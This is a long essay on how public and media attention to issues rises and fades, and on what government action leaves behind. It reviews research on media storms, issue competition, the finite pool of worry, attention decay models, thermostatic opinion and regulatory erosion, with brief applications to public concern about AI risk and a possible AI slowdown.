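Most news stories disappear after a day or two. Occasionally, coverage of one event or issue surges and takes up a large share of the news for a week or more. The political scientists Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave call this a media storm. A dramatic event usually starts a media storm, but many dramatic events never cause one. Coverage can also grow much faster than the problem.

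Once a media storm has started, editors accept smaller developments as news. A congressman's remark about food safety might not get a paragraph in an ordinary week, but it can make the front page when contaminated food is already in the news. Reporters covering the story also have sources and background material ready, which makes the next article easier to write.

Editors also copy one another, because they do not want to miss a story that their rivals have and because a rival's decision to run it suggests that it matters. McCombs and Shaw found considerable agreement among the Chapel Hill news sources on the main stories, and attributed part of it to newspapers' and broadcasters' reliance on news agencies. Nisbet and Huge add that regional editors often follow the leading national newspapers. The day after Kaufman's article, *USA Today*, *The Guardian*, CBS, Fox News and others reported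 the StarLink discovery, but *The New York Times* waited until Kraft's recall gave it a new development to report.

News outlets imitate one another, so the amount of coverage is an unreliable guide to how much new information there is. Twenty outlets may be covering the same laboratory test. Coverage can also fall quickly, because editors who picked up a story when their rivals did may drop it at the same time.

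Some surges in news coverage end because the story reaches a conclusion. In 2000, newspapers described two teams of scientists as racing to map the human genome. Nisbet and Huge counted 324 articles about the Human Genome Project that year in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. After both teams published their results, coverage fell steadily, to 80 articles in 2004, even though the research continued and many questions about its use remained unanswered.

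Public attention to an issue can also end because something bigger happens. Stem cell research was one of the most prominent subjects in American news in the summer of 2001, until the attacks of 11 September. StarLink never became that prominent. The discovery came during a very close presidential election, and the dispute over the Florida vote count soon drew attention away from the campaigners.

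### Why plant biotechnology stayed quiet

American newspapers had paid little attention to genetically modified crops for the previous two decades, which bad timing cannot explain. To find out why, Nisbet and Huge analysed 767 news and opinion articles published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. They recorded who wrote each article and how prominently it featured nine themes, including market prospects, regulation, ethics and political conflict.

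The number of articles rose slightly to 31 in 1987, then stayed below 20 a year for most of the 1990s. In those years, regulators approved a genetically modified tomato and several other products, and the biotechnology company Monsanto grew rapidly. Coverage peaked in 2000, but the subject was still minor. The two newspapers published 155 articles about it that year, compared with 774 about Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute, and more than 1,000 about the presidential election.

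Nisbet and Huge attribute much of this quiet to where the government made its decisions. In 1986, the Reagan administration divided responsibility for biotechnology among existing agencies and created no new regulation. Officials then dealt mainly with scientists and companies, and considered only short-term risks to health and the environment. Opponents could not stop a product by arguing that it would harm small farms. Officials made decisions gradually and in technical language, and reporters had few public disputes to describe.

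The type of reporter mattered too. Business reporters, who mostly covered markets and regulations, wrote 32% of the articles between 2000 and 2002, while political and general reporters wrote only 12%. A company's application for approval might affect its share price, but it rarely involves two opposing sides and a deadline for a reporter to write about.

When an issue reaches Congress or the White House, more groups can take part, and they can argue about ethics as well as technical evidence. Political reporters also start to cover it. Newspapers have more political reporters than science reporters and give them more space, and a vote in Congress gives them a conflict with an ending to write about. This happened with stem cell research, on which the two newspapers published 76 articles in 2000 and nearly 500 in 2001. Political and general reporters wrote a quarter of the 2001 coverage, and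 34% of it appeared on the opinion pages, compared with about 21% for plant biotechnology at its peak. Political conflict was also about twice as prominent as in the plant biotechnology coverage.

This attention is often temporary. Once politicians agree on a solution, they usually hand the details back to an agency, and specialist reporters take over again. A slowdown in AI could follow the same course. If company security staff and outside evaluators did most of the work, the slowdown would probably get the kind of coverage plant biotechnology got. A bill like the one Amodei has outlined could bring in political reporters, though perhaps only until Congress voted on it.

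The study cannot show how much of the difference came from where officials made decisions. Readers' lack of interest in plant biotechnology might have led editors to leave it to business reporters and also kept it out of Congress. Stem cell research would probably have caused more conflict wherever decisions were made, because it involved human embryos and so was connected to the long dispute over abortion. Coverage in the two newspapers may also differ from television or local news coverage.

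A bill in Congress does not guarantee coverage either. Representative Dennis Kucinich proposed bills every year through 2005 to require labeling and stricter testing of genetically modified food. All of them failed, and in 2003 and 2004 political and general reporters wrote only about 2% of the two newspapers' articles on the subject.

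## Why attention fades

Downs thought people turned away from a problem because it made them feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and because a newer problem took its place. Later researchers have measured boredom and competition between problems more closely than he could. They have also studied a simpler cause, that people talk less about any event as time passes. A new law can also reduce public demand for further action (political scientists call this the thermostatic response), but attention can fall without one.

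Why attention faded affects whether it will come back. An issue that a war pushed out of the news may return when the war ends. But if people had grown tired of the issue, the end of the war won't help much, and they will need to hear something new about it.

### Competition for limited space

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource. They called the places where people discuss and define problems, such as news outlets and legislatures, "public arenas". Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many issues it can handle at once. How much attention a problem gets therefore depends on competing problems as well as on how much harm it does.

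In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) showed how little room the news had for competing issues. The evening news on an American network ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually had eight. During a media storm, a single story can take up much of this space. Cable news had already added many more hours of coverage, but Zhu argued that the audience was the tighter limit. People have only so much free time, and he thought the main constraint was that they can process only a limited amount of information at once. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

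*The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, an article about blogs, summarizes what Hilgartner and Bosk thought a problem needed to win one of these places. Campaigners have to present it dramatically. They also have to keep finding new ways to connect it with current events, because arenas become saturated when the same message is repeated. If a charity reports every year that lead pipes have poisoned the same number of children, it will probably get less coverage each time, although the problem is as bad as before.

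Arenas also influence one another. A newspaper investigation may lead to a legislative hearing, which gives other reporters something to cover. Hilgartner and Bosk thought this feedback increased attention to a problem until the arenas had no more room, a rival problem displaced it or it lost its drama.

A problem that loses its place at the top can still get some attention. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe the model as a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities and most stay on the margins. A larger group in between gets some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain it. The environment after 1970 seems to fit this middle group.

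Rogers, Dearing and Chang argued in *AIDS in the 1980s* (1991) that this model complements Downs's cycle, because the cycle's stages describe how attention to an issue changes and competition explains why. If they are right, nobody can predict the length of a cycle from the issue alone, because it also depends on what else happens in the meantime.

### Zhu's test of competition

Hilgartner and Bosk suggested tests of their model. Zhu proposed and tested a stricter idea, that agenda-setting is a zero-sum process in which one issue can gain only what other issues lose. He thought researchers had assumed this in early studies, such as the one in Chapel Hill, but forgot it when they began to follow single issues over time. In a preliminary analysis, he found that leaving out rival issues exaggerated the effect of news coverage by 30% to 78%.

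His equation divides the change in public concern about an issue into people who join and people who leave:

$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i \left(M_{t-1}\times Q_{i,t-1}\right) - c\sum_i \left(N_{i,t-1}\times P_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $\Delta P_t$ is this week's change in the share of people who name the main issue as the country's most important problem, $P_{t-1}$ is last week's share, and $M_{t-1}$ is last week's coverage of the main issue. For each rival issue $i$, $Q_{i,t-1}$ is the share of people who named it last week and $N_{i,t-1}$ is its coverage that week. The numbers $b$ and $c$ set the strength of the two effects.

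Zhu multiplied coverage of each issue by public concern about the others because news about an issue can only win over people who are worried about something else. A week of heavy war coverage will win over many people if a third of the public is worried about the budget deficit, but few if almost everyone is already worried about the war.

He tested the equation on the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession, the three issues that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991. He measured coverage by counting stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news in each of 48 weeks, and he measured concern using 16 national polls.

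The deficit and the war competed for public attention, as he expected. News about the war drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again when the American-led military buildup intensified. In October, when the federal government shut down during a budget dispute, news about the deficit drew attention away from the war.

The recession was different. News about the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. News about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but these effects were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Zhu still counted them as support, which gave him four of the six relationships he had predicted, though a stricter count would give only two.

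The data were also limited. With 16 polls for 48 weeks, Zhu had to estimate most of the weekly figures by drawing straight lines between polls. The three issues made up only about 40% of the answers, so he could not track shifts to or from other answers. He had only totals for the whole public, which cannot show that any individual dropped one issue for another. His polls used the most-important-problem question, and the question itself makes issues compete.

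Other evidence suggests that issues do not always compete. Zhu himself cited a study that found coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases to be either unrelated or mutually reinforcing. *Situation or Social Problem*, an analysis of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, challenges the zero-sum rule on the ground that much news is not about social problems. An editor can make room for a story about a new problem by dropping a profile of an actor instead of a story about an old problem.

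Issues therefore do compete for public attention, but the effect depends on which issues are involved. A recession could compete particularly strongly with AI risk. If the pattern of 1990 held, people would shift their attention from AI to the economy, and stories about AI replacing workers might add to their economic worries instead of renewing their interest in AI risk.

### The finite pool of worry

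People may run short of concern as well as time and attention. Hilgartner and Bosk distinguished concern about problems that affect a person directly from "surplus compassion", the concern left over for everything else. A woman who has just lost her job may have little to spare for a famine abroad.

The psychologist Elke Weber made a similar proposal in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. According to her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Research on the 2008 recession gave this some support. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) recount in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* that earlier studies found the recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed this as doubt about whether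 the problem was real or serious.

COVID-19 was a much bigger test. If the hypothesis is right, a disease that threatened both people's health and their income should have greatly reduced their worry about climate change.

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, before the pandemic. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, they asked 1,858 of them the same questions. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the sample could not be mistaken for a change in opinion, as it could in two smaller surveys from that spring.

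Concern about climate change hardly moved. Answers to three of the four questions about its seriousness did not change significantly. On the fourth, its rated seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents were also slightly more likely than before to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the United Kingdom alone, the two were almost equal.

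Attention fell over the same period. Evensen and colleagues analysed about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. It compared self-reported attention and worry with the amount of discussion on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about it did not. The paper concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

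Worry about the two threats even tended to rise together, which Sisco (2020) summed up in an early presentation of the research as "worry begets worry". One possible reason is that people see the threats as similar. *Credible Threat* reports that they did in many ways, but Sisco and colleagues found that perceived similarity explained only part of the relationship.

These results are not conclusive. Britain had large climate protests between the two surveys, which Evensen and colleagues acknowledge could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. They thought this unlikely because few respondents had taken part and hearing about the protests was not linked to any change in opinion. Their questions also mostly measured beliefs about climate change rather than anxiety about it. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence on the hypothesis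 as mixed and cites other work in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

Surveys may also make concern look steadier than it is. In experiments, the psychologist Leaf Van Boven found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing (CU Boulder, 2020). A pollster's question about climate change may have the same effect, so people could be less worried in an ordinary week than their answers suggest.

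Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change became a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the 2008 recession, because opinions become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. AI risk is much newer to most people. Concern about it might hold as firmly as concern about climate change did in 2020, but it could be more like the weaker concern of 2008.

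### Saturation

People can also lose interest in a subject even when nothing has replaced it. Downs wrote of the public's "increasing boredom with major issues", but he had no way to separate boredom from the other causes. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model that includes both boredom and competition, and used it to explain why popular topics now come and go more quickly.

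Researchers first studied Twitter, recording the 50 most used hashtags worldwide for every hour from 2013 to 2016. The average hashtag spent a total of 17.5 hours in the top 50 in 2013, and 11.9 hours in 2016. The average peak stayed about as high, but hashtags reached it and fell from it faster.

The researchers found similar changes in Google searches, comments on Reddit, cinema ticket sales over four decades and phrases in a century of books, but almost no acceleration in citations of scientific papers or visits to Wikipedia pages. They suggest that popularity has less influence where people are looking for knowledge, which leaves open the possibility that specialists' attention keeps a steadier pace than the general public's.

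In their model, a topic grows when people copy what others are posting. It slows down as people get bored with it and as other topics compete for their time:

$$\frac{dL_i}{dt} = r_p L_i\left(1 - \frac{r_c}{K}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-\alpha(t-t')}L_i(t')\,dt' - c\sum_{j\neq i} L_j\right)$$

- $L_i$ is the amount of content about topic $i$ at time $t$, such as the number of posts with a given hashtag, and $dL_i/dt$ is how fast that amount is changing.
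- $r_p$ is the production rate, or how quickly existing content leads people to produce more.
- $r_c$ is the consumption rate, or how quickly people get through the content.
- $K$ is the carrying capacity, which helps to set the upper limit on growth.
- The integral adds up everything people have produced on the topic at each earlier moment $t'$. It counts old content for less than recent content, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the public forgets the old content.
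- $c$ is the strength of competition, and the final sum is the amount of content on all the other topics.

The bracket starts near 1 when a topic is new and has few rivals, so the topic grows rapidly. As people consume more content on the topic, the boredom term grows. The topic peaks when the boredom and competition terms add up to 1, and then it shrinks, which lets other topics grow. Meanwhile, the public gradually forgets the old content, so the topic can become popular again.

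A simplified case shows why faster communication makes peaks of attention briefer. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues solved the equation for a single topic with no rivals and an audience that never forgets. Attention peaks at $Kr_p/2r_c$ and totals $2K/r_c$ over the topic's life. If people produce and consume content twice as fast, $r_p$ and $r_c$ both double. The peak stays the same height, but attention rises and falls in half the time, so the total is halved.

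The researchers simulated 300 competing topics with the full model. They chose the settings to match how fast hashtags gained popularity in 2016, then found that changing only the communication rate reproduced the pattern of the earlier years.

A good match between the simulation and the data does not prove that boredom caused the decline, since nobody measured boredom. The researchers also say that two of their settings, the speed of forgetting and the strength of competition, are hard to measure in real data. Their simulation contains no outside events, so every rise and fall comes from the topics themselves, whereas public interest in a war or a series of accidents depends heavily on what happens next. The hours that a hashtag lasts are also a poor forecast for a political issue, which can stay prominent for months under many different hashtags.

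### Decay at two speeds

The model of saturation explains how a topic passes its peak, while a different model describes the long decline afterwards. Cristian Candia and colleagues (2019) noticed that attention to songs, films and scientific papers falls quickly at first and then much more slowly, and they explained this with two kinds of memory. Communicative memory lasts while people are talking about something, and cultural memory depends on records, such as books and articles, that people can consult later.

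Their formula gives the attention that remains after a time $t$:

$$S(t) = \frac{N}{p+r-q}\left[(p-q)\,e^{-(p+r)t} + r\,e^{-qt}\right]$$

*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020), which applies the same model to physics papers and patents, defines the symbols:

- $N$ is the total attention at the start, when $t = 0$.
- $p$ is the rate at which attention disappears from communicative memory.
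- $r$ is the rate at which attention passes from communicative memory to cultural memory, because people make records of what they are discussing.
- $q$ is the rate at which attention disappears from cultural memory.

The negative powers of $e$ make each term shrink by a steady percentage over time. The first term falls at the combined rate $p+r$, because attention leaves the conversation both when people forget and when they turn to records. The second term falls at the rate $q$, which is usually much smaller, so the first term accounts for most of the early drop and the second for the long tail.

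Candia and colleagues fitted the formula to citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million American patents, and to online interest in songs, films and athletes. The formula described the decline better than two simpler curves used by earlier researchers. The speed of the decline varied a great deal, with music staying in communicative memory for about 5.6 years and biographies of athletes for 20 to 30 years.

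The study tracked attention to papers and patents over time. For songs, films and athletes, it had only recent figures, so it compared older items with newer ones. This comparison assumes that a song from 1970 was once about as popular as a similar song is today. The study's formula describes the average of many comparable items and cannot predict when people will remember any one of them.

Attention to news changes much faster than yearly data can show. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that a formula fitted to yearly data does not apply to day-to-day changes, and proposes a separate model for them. But a fast decline followed by a slow one also appears over shorter periods. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) examines mentions of public figures in the 400 days after their deaths. It models these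 mentions as a burst that fades quickly to a constant baseline, which the person had built up while alive.

The burst fell below the baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. After about five weeks, it made up only a quarter of the remaining mentions. The decline was steepest at the start. The rate in the study implies that the burst in the news shrank by about 60% between the first day and the second.

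A famous person already has some public attention before a burst of interest. A policy issue that few people had heard of would start from a much lower baseline, and might keep hardly any attention after the burst ended.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a slow-fading remainder affects the total attention an issue receives.

Suppose attention to an issue stands at 100 points just after a dramatic event. Of these, 90 points fade quickly and halve every 2 weeks. The other 10 fade slowly and halve every 2 years, or 104 weeks. After $t$ weeks, the attention that remains is:

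$$A(t) = 90\times 2^{-t/2} + 10\times 2^{-t/104}$$

| Weeks after the event | Fast-fading points | Slow-fading points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 9.9 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| 26 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 52 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The formula has the same shape as Candia and colleagues' model. With $N$ at 100, it corresponds to weekly rates of about 0.313 for $p$, 0.034 for $r$ and 0.0067 for $q$. The 90 and the 10 are the sizes of the formula's two terms. They don't exactly match the attention from conversation and from records, because in that model the attention from records starts at zero and builds up while people talk.

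Point-weeks allow whole periods to be compared, with one point-week being one point of attention that lasts one week. Attention over the first 26 weeks totals about 498 point-weeks, with 260 from the fast-fading part and 239 from the slow-fading part (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). Over 52 weeks the total is about 699. The fast-fading part still supplies 260, since it had almost vanished by week 26, and the slow-fading part supplies 439.

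The first 26 weeks of the quiet period contribute 498 point-weeks and the next 26 contribute 201, so doubling the period to 52 weeks adds only about 40% to the total.

A second event that raises attention by 50 points, all of which fade at the fast rate, would add about 144 point-weeks, most of them within a month. Without a new event, it would take about 18 weeks after week 26 to accumulate as much. Two such events would add more than the whole second half-year would without them, so new events during a pause could matter more than its length.

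The result depends most on the size of the slow-fading part. Doubling the period would add about 66% if 30, instead of 10, of the original 100 points faded slowly, and almost nothing if none did.

The example also assumes that no rival issue takes attention away and that people do not get bored, so the public responds to the second event as readily as to the first. It further assumes that the second event comes early enough for its effect to fall within the period, and that it leaves no slow-fading attention of its own. If the second event led people to join a campaign group or subscribe to a newsletter, 144 would be too low.

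Finally, the total counts every point-week as equally useful. A week in which everyone talks about an issue adds as much to it as many months in which a few people follow the issue closely, although people may learn very different things from each.

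## How government action changes public demand and what it leaves behind

People sometimes stop asking the government to act because it has already done part of what they wanted. In a poll, this can look just like boredom, even if they care about the problem as much as ever.

### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared public opinion to the thermostat in a heated room. When the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat calls for heat. Once the room is warm enough, the call stops, although nobody has changed the setting. As a formula:

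$$R = P^* - P$$

- $R$ is the relative preference, or how much more of a policy the public wants than it has. A negative number means the public wants less.
- $P^*$ is the level of the policy that the public prefers.
- $P$ is the current level. People can react only to changes they know about, so in practice this is the level they think they have.

Public demand for more government action can fall because the government has done more or because people now want less action overall. Only the first is a thermostatic response.

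Suppose ten people rate how strictly the government should regulate an industry, from 0 (no rules) to 10. They choose 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the current level is 2. When a pollster asks whether there is too little regulation, too much or about the right amount, all ten answer "too little". The government then passes a law that raises the level to 6. Now five people say "too little", two say "about right" and three say "too much". Net demand, the percentage who want more regulation minus the percentage who want less, has fallen from 100 to 20, even though nobody's preferred level has changed.

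Now suppose the law fails and people lose interest, so each person's preferred level drops by 4 while regulation stays at 2. The pollster gets the same answers, and net demand is again 20.

To tell the two cases apart, the pollster would have to ask about the law itself. If people favour whichever level is closer to the one they want, nine of the ten in the first case would rather keep the law than return to the old rules. In the second case, only one would want the government to pass it.

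Net demand, like concern, can be high when attention is low. People who are satisfied with a new law probably think about the problem less and so would be less likely to name it when asked for the most important problem, but Wlezien did not test this.

### The evidence from American spending

Wlezien tested the formula on the US federal budget, which changes every year and has exact figures. Since 1973, the General Social Survey had regularly asked Americans whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on various programmes. He calculated net support for more spending as in the example, then compared yearly changes in that support with changes in appropriations, the sums that Congress authorizes agencies to spend. The comparison ran from 1977 to 1991 and covered defence and five social programmes: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare.

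The surveys did not show how much spending people preferred, so he had to estimate changes in $P^*$ from other answers. For defence, he used the percentage of people who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. For the social programmes, he used people's expectations about the economy, because earlier research had found that optimism made Americans more liberal.

Net support for more defence spending fell by 2.70 points for every 1% rise in defence appropriations after inflation. Net support for more social spending fell by only 0.18 points for every 1% rise in the five social programmes taken together. People did not respond reliably to spending on any single social programme except welfare. Wlezien suggested that they might have heard that President Reagan had cut "social programs" without hearing which ones.

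The defence result is based on only 15 yearly changes and a rough measure of what people preferred. But when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years when the defence budget grew fastest, the estimate fell only to 2.46 points.

Wlezien found no reliable public response to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration. Americans cared less about these subjects, and he concluded that they did not learn much about the government's decisions on them. A thermostatic response therefore requires the public to notice what the government has done. Later work by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), found that television and newspapers gave a good signal of which way policy was moving. The public as a whole responded to it, not just the best-informed people.

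The thermostatic model may not apply to every issue. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues apply it to partisan issues, which account for most of the questions pollsters ask. They think opinion follows different patterns on nonpartisan issues and on issues where society's values are slowly changing. If AI risk does not become a partisan issue, Wlezien's results may be a poor guide to it.

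His results also come from government budgets. A voluntary delay by an AI company has no published figure that reporters can compare with last year's, so people may not notice it or may think it is much larger than it is.

### Symbolic reassurance

In Wlezien's data, people reacted when Congress approved money, with no separate reaction when agencies spent it. The distinction usually matters little, because agencies spend most of what Congress gives them. But the finding suggests that an announcement could satisfy the public even if little happened afterwards.

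The political scientist Murray Edelman thought this was common. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he gave two reasons why a group might stay quiet about a policy. Its members may not be interested, because they are indifferent or think they cannot change anything. Or they may have been satisfied, either by real benefits or by a symbol, such as a new law or agency that suggests someone has dealt with the threat.

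In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) expected massive protests if private companies were free to impose large electricity price increases every year or two. When a state commission approved the same increases, few people complained in public. Similarly, he wrote that passing laws against pollution gave worried people a sense of victory, though it was usually unclear whether the laws came with the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters.

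In Wlezien's formula, a symbolic measure raises the perceived level of policy much more than the actual level. Suppose the law in the earlier example had raised regulation only from 2 to 3, but all ten people believed regulation had risen to 6. Net demand would still have fallen to 20.

Edelman thought symbols worked best when many people were anxious about something and the facts were hard to judge. Electricity customers, for example, cannot easily tell whether a commission has kept prices down, whereas people in a poor neighbourhood who want a traffic light know whether they have one. AI risk resembles the electricity case, since most people who worry about it have no way to check whether a model is safe.

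The officials responsible need not be deceiving anyone. Edelman thought the most powerful symbols came from people who believed in them. He also acknowledged that many policies have effects anyone can see.

Edelman's theory is difficult to disprove. If people are content after a law passes, Edelman could say a symbol reassured them, and Wlezien could say they got what they wanted. Customers who think prices would be even higher without a commission might be right. Researchers can't tell which explanation is correct from public opinion alone, so they have to find out what the law changed.

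The first check is whether the law provides staff, money and legal powers, and whether anyone has used them. The second is whether the regulated companies are doing something costly that they would not otherwise do, such as delaying a product. The parts of the law that politicians advertise may be a poor guide to its effects. Edelman wrote in his 1964 book that the provisions that matter least for who gets what "are most widely publicized" (quoted in Econlib's *A Must Read*, 2010).

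Another clue is how hard the affected companies fight. A commenter on the Econlib post asked why banks would oppose a candidate to lead a new financial regulator if her appointment were purely symbolic. Another replied that the banks might only be making a show of opposing her. Lobbying spending is therefore better evidence than companies' public statements.

At least some public satisfaction follows real results. Johnson and colleagues (2005) compared American states over time and found that environmental policy reduced public concern when water pollution had actually fallen.

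### What a burst of attention builds

Downs knew that agencies created at the peak of attention usually survived. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave these agencies a much larger role in their account, arguing that a brief burst of attention can shape policy for decades because it changes who makes the decisions afterwards.

The theory of punctuated equilibrium starts from the limits on attention. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) point out that a government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving most of them to small communities of specialists, since Congress and the president can deal with only a few at a time. Policy usually changes slowly under the specialists. Occasionally an issue reaches Congress and the president, who may rewrite the rules and set up new institutions. The issue then goes back to the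 specialists, who have to work under the new arrangements.

Crime policy in the 1960s followed this pattern. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and inflation-adjusted federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972. After 1968, the three measures of attention no longer moved together, and crime policy returned to specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues say nobody can tell which of the three started the rise, because each reinforced the others.

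In positive feedback, one change makes further changes more likely, while negative feedback counteracts change, as a thermostat does. Baumgartner and Jones say in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that the political system has both, though not at the same time for the same issue. A first law may therefore increase demand for more laws, if the hearings and speeches about it alarm people who had not been paying attention. The fall in demand that Wlezien describes would become visible only after this surge had passed.

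The institutional residue of a burst of attention is the laws, agencies, budgets and organisations that remain after attention has fallen. These can change form. Peters and Hogwood found that 76% of the changes to federal commerce organisations in the 1940s replaced one organisation with another.

### Enthusiasm, criticism and nuclear power

A burst of attention can leave very different institutions behind, depending on whether people are excited or afraid. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), a book outline, contrasts a "wave of enthusiasm" with a "wave of criticism", and American nuclear power went through both.

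In 1955, Americans expected nuclear power to produce electricity that would be "too cheap to meter". The government put people who shared this hope in charge of it. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, in which a small group controls an area of policy with the support of a simple, attractive image. As long as people associated nuclear power with progress and expertise, outsiders had little reason or opportunity to interfere.

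Two decades later, most Americans thought nuclear power was dangerous. Its opponents had replaced the image of progress with one of accidents and environmental damage, and the monopoly began to collapse. The separation of powers in the United States helped the opponents, because a group that fails in one part of government can try another, such as a state or a different committee of Congress. In 1974, Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not have to promote the industry.

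The industry declined partly because its image changed and partly because the cost of building reactors rose sharply in the 1970s. Similar reversals happened with other technologies, including pesticides. In 1957, Department of Agriculture officials persuaded the government that they could wipe out the fire ant, and aircraft sprayed pesticide over almost all of the South. Two decades later, the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

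Institutions created when the public is enthusiastic about a technology usually protect it from critics, while those created when the public is critical give critics some power over it. This matters for AI because the public has reasons for both enthusiasm and criticism. A single agency that helped AI companies grow and also judged whether their models were safe would repeat the design of the Atomic Energy Commission. Such institutions are not permanent, however. The commission lasted less than thirty years, even though the nuclear industry and its allies in government had defended it.

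### Why some reforms erode

A law can stay in force after it stops having an effect. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that a reform was more likely to last if it broke up the institutions behind the old policy and led companies and other groups to invest in the new one.

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and arranged to close the agency that had controlled fares and routes. Airlines then reorganised their businesses around competition, which made the old system very hard to restore, and deregulation lasted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and paid for this by ending many tax breaks. But the same congressional committees could still grant new ones, interest groups kept asking for them, and Congress added many over the following years.

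*Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, by Melnick, describes Marver Bernstein's 1955 account of how regulation weakens. Bernstein thought that most regulatory laws came from brief periods of intense political agitation. When public attention declined, politicians lost interest too, and the agency had to fight its political battles alone. It gradually became passive and wanted good relations with the companies it regulated, which ended in what Bernstein called its "surrender to the regulated".

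A company that bears the cost of a rule can have much more reason to keep watching it than the people who benefit. Suppose a rule costs one company $50 million a year and is worth $2 a year to each of 50 million people. The total benefit is $100 million, twice the cost. But the company will pay lawyers to attend every meeting about the rule, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to protect $2. The economist Mancur Olson argued that the beneficiaries also hope others will do the work for them, so large groups with small individual stakes are difficult to organise.

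Environmental laws show that this erosion is not inevitable. Reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew about Bernstein's argument and designed laws to prevent the outcome he described. They wrote detailed rules and strict deadlines, encouraged judges to review agencies' decisions and allowed citizens to sue. Melnick concluded in 1998 that they had largely succeeded. The Environmental Protection Agency continued to confront the companies it regulated, and environmental rules became stricter over time.

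Environmental groups also did much of the monitoring for the public. They used small contributions from many people to pay staff who followed the details. When a law was in danger, they could alert millions of voters who supported environmental protection but normally ignored the issue. One tactic was to publish the "Dirty Dozen", a list of the legislators with the worst environmental records. Legislators knew these voters could be alerted, so they had reason to be careful even when the voters were paying no attention. In early 1996, Republican pollsters warned that attacks in Congress on environmental programmes were seriously damaging the party.

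Public concern can therefore protect a law without constant attention, as long as somebody is ready to turn that concern into attention when needed. But it is easier to defend an existing law this way than to pass a new one. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s but passed them only in 1990. Melnick also partly credits wider changes in American politics, including more active courts and more hostile journalists, so the same legal design might work less well elsewhere.

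### A weak law that grew stronger

American antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from forming monopolies, became more effective after the public had lost interest in it. *What Happened to the Antitrust Movement?* (Hofstadter, 1964) describes how there were few prosecutions while the movement was active and more after it had ended.

Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, when many Americans were afraid of the new giant corporations. The law was vague, judges weakened it, and governments rarely enforced it. Under President Theodore Roosevelt, the Justice Department's antitrust staff had five lawyers and four stenographers. From 1891 to 1938, the government brought an average of nine cases a year. Franklin Roosevelt's administration revived enforcement in the late 1930s and brought 85 cases in 1940. By 1962, the Antitrust Division had 300 lawyers and brought 92 cases,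 although most people had come to accept large corporations.

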